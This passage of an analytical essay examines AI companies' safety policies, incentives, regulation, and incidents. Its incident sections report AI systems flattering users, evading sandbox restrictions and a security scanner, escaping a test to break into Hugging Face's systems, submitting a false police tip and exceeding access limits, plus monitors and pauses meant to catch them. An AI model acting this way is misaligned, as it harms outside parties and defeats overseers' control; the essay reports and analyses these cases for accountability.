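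On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a policy that contains no such unilateral commitment. Anthropic (2026) said that the capability thresholds had proved much harder to apply than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave an ambiguous result, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. It also said that governments had moved slowly and that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that judged the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

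The main reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an executive had told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The race models give this argument some support, because in them a single careful lab does little to reduce the danger. But every company can reason the same way, and if they all do, nobody pauses.

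Anthropic hoped its example would change what competitors did, and it believes this partly worked, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Weak commitments could spread in the same way. Several companies also judge their own risk against their competitors'. Google DeepMind allows itself to consider how much risk it adds to what rivals already create, and Meta's strictest threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible. Once one company releases a dangerous model with poor safeguards, each of the others can argue that its own release adds little risk.

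In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead and no competitor is about to catch up. The other is when all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. Neither covers a close race against a careless rival, where the old promise would have been hardest to keep. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise before having to choose between delaying a model and falling behind.

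Later versions of the policy made smaller changes. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. It later gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The policy also protects staff who report breaches and provides for an outside check, about once a year, of the company's "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

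AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic was basically replacing hard commitments with arguments that it finds reasonable itself. He credited the company for doing so openly, which he considered much better than quietly changing the policy just before a release.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its stricter security standard so that it no longer required protection against certain insiders, including employees working under pressure from a foreign state. A week later it released Claude Opus 4, a model that required that standard. Anthropic called the revision minor, but SaferAI's researchers marked the company down for weakening the standard without justification.

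The same standard is also the best evidence that a written commitment can change practice. Anthropic says that its policy led it to develop better filters against requests about chemical and biological weapons, which it activated that same month at a reasonable cost. This is the company's own account, and Anthropic might have built the filters anyway, since some competitors without the same policy installed similar ones. Still, a specific promise with a deadline set by the next model is much more likely to have had this effect than a general statement about valuing safety.

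Anthropic also published its own lapses. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six because it thought rushing made the tests worse. That may be right, but rules also loosen over time through changes like this, each made for a sensible reason.

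Other companies revised their frameworks with less explanation. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in many places. It had promised to notify law enforcement immediately, but the revised version said only that it may do so. Google DeepMind had named the three councils responsible for its decisions, but a later version referred only to an "appropriate governance function". The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause.

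### What an outside reviewer could see

Anthropic's new policy replaced the promise to pause with regular reports on the risks of its models, some of which outsiders would review. One reviewer is METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. In May 2026 it published a review of the first risk report's section on automated AI research (METR, 2026). METR updated the review because it expected Anthropic to revise the text.

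Under the policy, Anthropic gives such reviewers the report without most of the public version's redactions. They judge whether it contains enough information and how strong its reasoning is, explain where they disagree with its main claims, and recommend ways to reduce the risk. They may publish criticism of Anthropic if they leave out confidential details. A full review is compulsory only when a report covers highly capable models and its public version omits important information. In February, Anthropic said that its models did not yet require one.

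METR's review is better evidence than any of the ratings, because METR saw material that the public did not. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence suggested. If the risk is low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, the conclusion that it is low will become less secure with each more capable model, whatever happens to the company's culture.

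Pressure also comes from public criticism. In its July index, the Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to restore its promise to pause and to replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the institute's survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, citing the number of companies that now answer the questionnaire. However, a company can answer it without changing anything else.

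Such criticism might work as an incentive, as OSHA's press releases did, if it makes recruiting harder or worries investors. It is too early to tell.

### Pay and promotion

None of the 132 criteria, questions and headings in the three ratings covers how companies pay or promote their staff. This is a large gap, because pay is the incentive that the theory describes most precisely, and companies disclose little about it. Privately held companies don't have to publish their executives' pay unless they list their shares in the United States. A listing would show whether executives' bonuses depend on safety, but not how product managers get promoted.

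The best-documented case at a large software company concerns cybersecurity. In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's email service and read messages of senior US officials. A government review board concluded in 2024 that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. That May, Microsoft said it would tie part of its top executives' pay to progress on security. Brad Smith, the company's president, told Congress in June that cybersecurity would determine a third of the individual-performance part of each executive's bonus and would be a priority in every employee's performance review.

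A third of one part of a bonus is a modest incentive for people who receive most of their pay in shares. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for the year to June 2024, and he received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. His total pay still rose 63%, to $79.1 million.

The results published since then are mostly counts of work done. In September 2024, for example, Microsoft reported that it had removed 730,000 unused applications from its systems. Removing them can reduce risk, because each forgotten application is a possible way in for attackers, but the figure comes from Microsoft and measures a safety practice rather than its effect. In July 2025 attackers broke into many organisations through flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software that an earlier fix had not fully closed. This does not prove that the pay link failed, since nobody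 knows how many other attacks it prevented. As with Boeing's new bonus, evidence from one company without a comparison group cannot show whether the link works.

### What the law asks for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security promise to promote a healthy risk culture. In the Code's examples of such a culture, leaders explain the safety framework to staff, employees can challenge decisions about risk, and risk assessors have enough independence and the right incentives to work without bias. Other examples are that staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and that the company acts on internal reports and does not retaliate against workers who take information about serious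 risks to the authorities.

This goes further than the ratings because it covers incentives and calls for evidence from staff as well as written policy. But companies do not have to follow every example, and a company that runs its own survey can choose what to ask and when. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The fines also give companies a reason to write promises that are hard to break. A developer that commits to three weeks of testing can be fined for stopping after two, while one that commits to "appropriate" testing probably can't be fined for doing the same. Rules on what a framework must contain, such as those in the EU Code, can limit this effect.

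The law also protects whistleblowers. A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the state's attorney general, the federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and inform their directors every quarter. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed her anyway.

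The law's definitions limit these protections. A covered employee is someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. These provisions would not protect a product manager who warns that a chatbot is encouraging self-harm, or a tester on the tax assistant, although other labour laws might. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymised yearly summary of the reports from covered employees, which will give outsiders some information about warnings inside AI companies that does not come from the companies.

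## What AI incidents and insiders' accounts show

An incident can show what a company's staff did when keeping a published promise was inconvenient. Since 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic have described several of their own failures, sometimes with dates and the reasons for particular decisions. Former employees of these companies have given their own accounts and reached harsher conclusions. Neither group is impartial, but in four cases the record is detailed enough to examine what the company knew beforehand, who could have stopped events, what pressure those people were under and what changed afterwards.

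### An update that flattered ChatGPT's users

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. About 500 million people a week used ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April staff could see something was wrong. They changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day.

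The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Before the launch, some experienced testers said the new version felt slightly off. They worried mostly about its tone, and nobody named sycophancy as the problem, although staff had been discussing that risk for a while. Other OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch checks. The automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. OpenAI put these results ahead of the testers' doubts and launched, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

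Like Thiokol's engineers before the Challenger launch, the testers had a doubt they could not prove. The safety tests that could block a launch at OpenAI mostly covered deliberate misuse. OpenAI used tests of the model's own misbehaviour, such as deception, mainly to track progress. No rule made a tester's unease about a model's personality a reason to delay a launch.

User approval also influenced both the training and the trial. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT to the signals it trains the model on, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. The trial then judged the result partly by the same kind of rating, so it was a weak check on the flattery that training had introduced. Challenger's two O-rings had a similar shared weakness, because cold could disable both.

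Average approval ratings can also hide rare harm. Suppose flattery seriously harms one user in 1,000. A trial with 5,000 users will include about five such people, and their ratings will barely change an average that includes thousands of satisfied users. Among 500 million users, the same rate means 500,000 people harmed.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the trials look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, let volunteers try some versions early and announce small updates. The first promise matters most because it changes who can stop a launch and on what evidence. Anyone with access to OpenAI's records could check whether it has been kept by counting the launches that staff have since delayed because of testers' doubts alone.

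### A model that kept looking for a way round

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a failure that the company handled better. OpenAI had trained a general-purpose model to work alone for very long periods, and the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. A limited number of employees used it under monitoring. Earlier models had stopped and reported back when a restriction blocked them, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI's pre-release tests had not revealed the difference.

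In one task, staff had told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions called for posting them on the public website GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment and then posted the results on GitHub. In another task, it disguised a password so that a security scanner would not recognise it, and openly wrote that this was the purpose.

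OpenAI paused access. Staff turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. When they replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access.

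Stopping was relatively easy here because few people had access, somebody was watching, and no customer was waiting for the model. The evidence for the improvement also comes from OpenAI's own replay of a small set of cases. When the new monitor interrupts a session, the decision to continue falls to the employee using the model, who usually wants the result. OpenAI has also been adjusting the monitor to interrupt less often. That is sensible if most alarms are false, but NASA's standards also slipped through a series of individually sensible changes.

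The pause did not stop the method from spreading. OpenAI quickly closed the post on GitHub, but other people working on the benchmark had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries credit it, including one that an Anthropic model produced. Nobody was hurt, because the method was only a better way to train a small language model. A dangerous method would have spread the same way, and pausing could not have recalled it.

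### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using weaker safeguards than its products have. The tests were supposed to run in isolation, but agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, got out of the test environment. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, to look for answers. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

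According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents had reached the internet without permission. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. Security staff opened an incident the next day, closed the gaps they found, and the tests resumed. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. As at NASA before the Challenger launch, people in the organisation had the relevant knowledge, but it did not reach those who decided whether to go ahead.

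OpenAI also had monitors that could have raised the alarm. They read the reasoning that models write down while they work, and the company ran them on many training runs and on most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. It also found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and controls. The company had therefore already designed safeguards that would probably have prevented or shortened the incident, but it did not use them in these tests.

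Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, concluded that the real issue was OpenAI's sloppiness. The test asked the system to hack, he pointed out, so nobody should be surprised that it did. That is only part of the explanation, because OpenAI found in its records that one of the model's training runs had increasingly rewarded similar cheating. Some agents continued after writing that the attack was probably unauthorised, while others refused to take part. The test also made matters worse by including 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI now also rewards models in training for reporting that a task is broken or for stopping safely.

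Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. An alert went off at OpenAI on 19 July, and staff connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July. That same day, OpenAI published its account of the long-running model, which mentioned no serious evasion of safeguards since the company had restored access. The statement concerned one model in limited use and may have been accurate, but it gave readers too favourable a picture of OpenAI's oversight as a whole. OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in on 21 July.

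OpenAI attributes the incident to missing monitors, weak isolation and unclear rules for passing on warnings. It does not discuss deadlines, targets or pay, the evidence that matters most to the argument about incentives. In NYU's *What Went Wrong*, the computer scientist Justin Cappos blames competition, which gives companies little reason to adopt safety controls that their rivals do without. The race models predict the same, but these general explanations cannot show why somebody left the monitors off these particular tests. An expert told Scientific American that letting the agents get so far was "probably slightly reckless in some ways".

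In response, OpenAI paused some of the training of its latest models, moved staff to security work and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It now requires monitoring whenever models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, released that summer, are trained or tested with access to tools. Staff who receive the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. New rules also specify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

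Days after the disclosure, safety experts had told Fortune (2026) that the models might have crossed a threshold at which OpenAI's own policy required a pause in development. The company may therefore have paused because of its policy, the publicity, or alarm at what had happened. It accepted delays in the middle of a race, which the simplest race models would not predict, but it did so after the harm had occurred.

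### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, two days after Hugging Face's announcement, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on a website that collects public tips about unsolved murders for the Philadelphia police, indicating that it might have information on one of them. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

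The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. Most of the delay was in detection. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the tip was discovered on 28 September, 72 days after the event, and that Anthropic told the police nine days later. The company found out too late to stop the tip, but whoever let a model act on real websites could have prevented it by blocking form submissions.

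The tip was one of several cases Anthropic disclosed that week. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which the company published on 9 October, describes models that ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real site, or got round a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. It withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request, so outsiders cannot check that judgement. The false tip is an exception, because the police found it in their own records and confirmed that it had gone no further.

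Afterwards Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and said it was changing its training. It had already had reason to restrict access. On 23 July, while reviewing its hacking tests, the company found that Claude might have reached the internet during some of them, and it stopped all such tests that day. Other kinds of test kept their access until October. The July response covered only the kind of test that had already gone wrong, which is common when organisations respond to incidents.

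One safeguard that Anthropic added after the summer would probably not have caught the model's tip to the police. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that detects when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. But the model that sent the tip was using access that Anthropic had given it on purpose.

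### How long failures stay hidden

Anthropic looked for break-ins by its own models only because OpenAI had disclosed one. Fortune (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test sessions and found three in which Claude had got into real systems from an outside partner's test environment. The search missed some sessions that had also had internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found these in August while collecting records for METR, the outside evaluator, and discovered a fourth break-in from January. An automatic scan of about 481 million records then picked out 9.2 million for closer review, which found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

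| Incident | Event | Company recognised or acted on it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT update | 24 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | 3 days |
| OpenAI agents reach the internet | 26 May 2026 | 19 July 2026, when it began stopping the tests | 54 days |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 72 days |
| Claude's earliest known break-in | January 2026 | August 2026 | About 7 months |

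The failure in a public product was discovered fastest, because millions of people were using it. The failures in internal tests affected outsiders who had not noticed any trouble or did not know where it came from. Those failures stayed hidden until an alarm went off or somebody searched old records. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but they bear on the main dispute between OpenAI and its critics, over whether a company should release AI systems in order to learn what is wrong with them.

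### The dispute over releasing in steps

Under what it calls iterative deployment, OpenAI releases systems in steps, watches how people use them and improves the safeguards before the next step. In 2025 the company said it no longer expected the first human-level AI to arrive in a sudden jump. If progress is gradual, it argued in a passage quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Gradual release also gives society time to adapt and lets people benefit sooner. After the trouble with its long-running model, OpenAI added the more practical argument that tests never quite match real use, so some failures will appear only in use, and it is better to find them while few people have access and staff can still pause.

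The company's critics had objected to this account before. In March 2025 Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused it of rewriting its history. OpenAI had described its caution in holding back GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019 as out of proportion to the model's power. According to Fortune (2025), Brundage thought the new account made the company more inclined to release a model unless somebody had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. His objection, like the argument on the eve of the Challenger launch, was about the burden of proof.

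David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, made the most detailed objection. In three and a half years there, he had helped draft its safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", he described iterative deployment as trial and error. He said the approach "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the systems become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026).

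Robinson gave the Hugging Face break-in and a later incident as examples. In the later one, a model in training got round the limits on its internet access. According to a summary of his essay in the Israeli newspaper Globes, *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*, the monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut the model down automatically, although it was supposed to. OpenAI had promised better monitoring and faster responses after the Hugging Face break-in, and the later incident suggests that it had put only part of that promise into practice.

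Robinson's central argument is that an AI company cannot rely on fixing its mistakes afterwards if a failure could be irreversible. He cited Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined OpenAI's board and had warned that humans could soon lose control of AI in a catastrophic and irreversible way. Robinson pointed out that a nuclear power station has backup systems so that a broken part or a human error need not lead to disaster. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* quotes his view that AI companies work "with far less redundancy and rigor than this".

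A short calculation shows why the two sides can agree on the facts and still disagree. Suppose that a company releases *n* systems, that each has a probability *f* of failing seriously, and that a share *r* of these failures is beyond repair. The chance of at least one irreparable failure is

1 − (1 − fr)ⁿ

With 20 systems and a one-in-five chance of failure each time, the chance of at least one irreparable failure is 0.4% if one failure in 1,000 is beyond repair, and 18% if one in 20 is. OpenAI argues that learning from use lowers the failure rate, *f*, while Robinson argues that more capable systems may raise the irreparable share, *r*. If learning halved *f* while *r* rose from one in 1,000 to one in 20, the chance of an irreparable failure would still rise from 0.4% to almost 10%. Nobody knows the true values, and the disagreement is largely about how fast *r* is rising.

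OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, it also said it was working with more external evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. The pause after Hugging Face is evidence that OpenAI is willing to stop, but it doesn't resolve Robinson's objection, because the company stopped after a failure that happened to be repairable.

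The Hugging Face case also causes difficulties for both sides. The model responsible was not intended for release, so a more cautious release policy would not have prevented the break-in. If Robinson is right, companies need to be more careful earlier, when they train and test models. OpenAI defends iterative deployment provided that access is limited, somebody is monitoring and staff can intervene. Its long-running model met these conditions, but the GPT-4o update reached all users within two days with no test for sycophancy, and nobody was running the monitors on the hacking tests. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a company in a hurry will keep to its own conditions.

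OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a similar point in September, writing that the need for powerful defensive AI "must not" become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Critics doubt that such statements affect launches. Koch (2026) and two other supporters of whistleblowers point out in the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that Pachocki also said he wanted to prevent a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Two days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which is harder to monitor according to its own documentation.

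Robinson demanded that AI companies rely more on safety expertise from other fields. Robinson also demanded that, before companies build much more capable systems, researchers develop the science to ensure that such systems behave well when nobody is watching. The lack of that science limits how much expertise from other fields can achieve. AI companies can borrow practices from aviation and nuclear power, such as backup systems and the duty to stop when in doubt, but they can't borrow knowledge of how AI models fail. Those industries also gained much of their knowledge by trial and error.

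### Three dismissals, described by both sides

On 1 October 2026, two days after the White House accord, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information, and the newspaper reported that the case concerned confidential information allegedly shared with an outside safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that the three denied any misconduct in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees and board members, published on 8 October.

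The three safety researchers OpenAI fired described different circumstances. Korbak had been a point of contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the company told him it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI models' reasoning readable, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could still see because of a technical error, and reported it within minutes.

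The three also denied leaking information to the press. In the letter, described in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they wrote that they had coordinated with board members and senior executives on their contacts with outsiders. They worried that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, and not to treat the dismissals as a reason to abandon it.

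OpenAI responded on 9 October in a statement reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They did not say what the breach was, citing the privacy of employment matters. They said OpenAI does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns and is "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. They also said they were completing contracts with outside safety assessors, and they agreed with the letter that the industry needs to keep its models monitorable.

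Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. A company may have to dismiss a researcher who gives away secrets, however good her motives, and may have legal reasons for silence. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, who had left the company in July, took a middle position. He thought safety researchers should not be free to disclose whatever technical secrets they like, but that everything depended on what kind of information they had mishandled. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reports his comment in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026).

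OpenAI's rule about mistakes made in good faith is the principle of a just culture, but it encourages people to speak only if they can tell which actions it protects. Employees now know that three colleagues who worked with outside evaluators or other companies have lost their jobs, but not what the three did wrong. Cautious employees may respond by telling evaluators less, even if the dismissals were justified. OpenAI could reduce the damage by letting someone both sides trust see the evidence and publish a conclusion. The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 may not help an employee who confides in an outside evaluator.

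### How much weight these accounts can bear

People who resign in protest are not a random sample of a company's staff. If 2% of 1,000 employees leave unhappy each year, there will be 20 critics a year, whether the other 980 are content or frightened. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was asked in a New Yorker profile why so many safety researchers had left, and said that his "vibes" did not fit much of traditional AI safety. On this view, departures partly reflect a difference in outlook. That explanation involves neither fear nor neglect, but it would be less reassuring if the people who remain to check his decisions are those who share his outlook.

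The complaint has also been consistent over time. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on aligning AI with human intentions, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety culture had lost out to "shiny products". Robinson, who held a different job, made much the same charge more than two years later. Either the problem has persisted or the same kind of person keeps leaving, and the testimonies alone cannot show which.

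Some readers suspected Robinson's motives. Commenters quoted by Phoenix wanted everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. Disclosure would be useful but would not settle much. An employee who still holds shares loses money if her criticism lowers their price, which makes the criticism more credible, while one who has sold them can be frank without that risk. Robinson also hired a public relations firm to deal with the attention, according to Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, and said the decision to speak was entirely his own. Other critics allege that such resignations form a coordinated campaign, which the people concerned deny.

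It helps to separate the statements in an insider's account that others can check from those they cannot. Robinson's view that the culture is broken is a judgement, but his statement that a monitor failed to stop a model can be checked against OpenAI's records, and he based it on an incident that the company had itself reported. He also said he left instead of fighting for change from within because he and his colleagues were so busy with the next model that they had no time for anything fundamental. This is direct evidence of time pressure on the staff who write safety reports, although it comes from one person and does not show that a particular test was cut short.

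Some parts of the companies' own accounts are also more reliable than others. There is little reason to disbelieve OpenAI when it admits something embarrassing, such as that it ignored its testers' doubts or that a warning from May did not reach the right people. Its claims that the new safeguards work are less reliable, because it has an interest in them and ran the tests. A company also chooses which events to describe. Koch notes that OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Altman conceded that the company had not been as fast as it would have liked.

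OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate the Hugging Face incident and publish their own report. But according to the newsletter Obsolete, it did not let them examine a later event in which agents took control of a whole cluster of its research servers. In the AI cases, the company under investigation set the limits of the inquiry, which did not happen with Challenger or Texas City. The material it left out may include the information about deadlines and bonuses that its own accounts lack.

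Near misses are even harder to see. A false tip that ends up in a spam folder harms nobody, so outsiders have no reason to look for it, and the company learns of it only if it searches. Companies that search and publish will therefore tend to look worse than companies that do neither. If one developer has 20 such incidents and finds 90% of them, while another has 60 and finds 10%, the careful developer will report 18 and the careless one 6. Anthropic has published the results of a search through hundreds of millions of records. Playtech, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Google's model Gemini broke into three companies in the spring of 2026.

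Incident counts therefore can't rank companies by their safety culture, and incentives based on them would be harmful. If journalists, customers or regulators punish a company in proportion to what it reports, the easiest response is to search less. A regulator could avoid this by requiring every developer to run the same search on a sample of its test records chosen by an outside body, and by penalising companies only for failing to look for incidents or report them in time.
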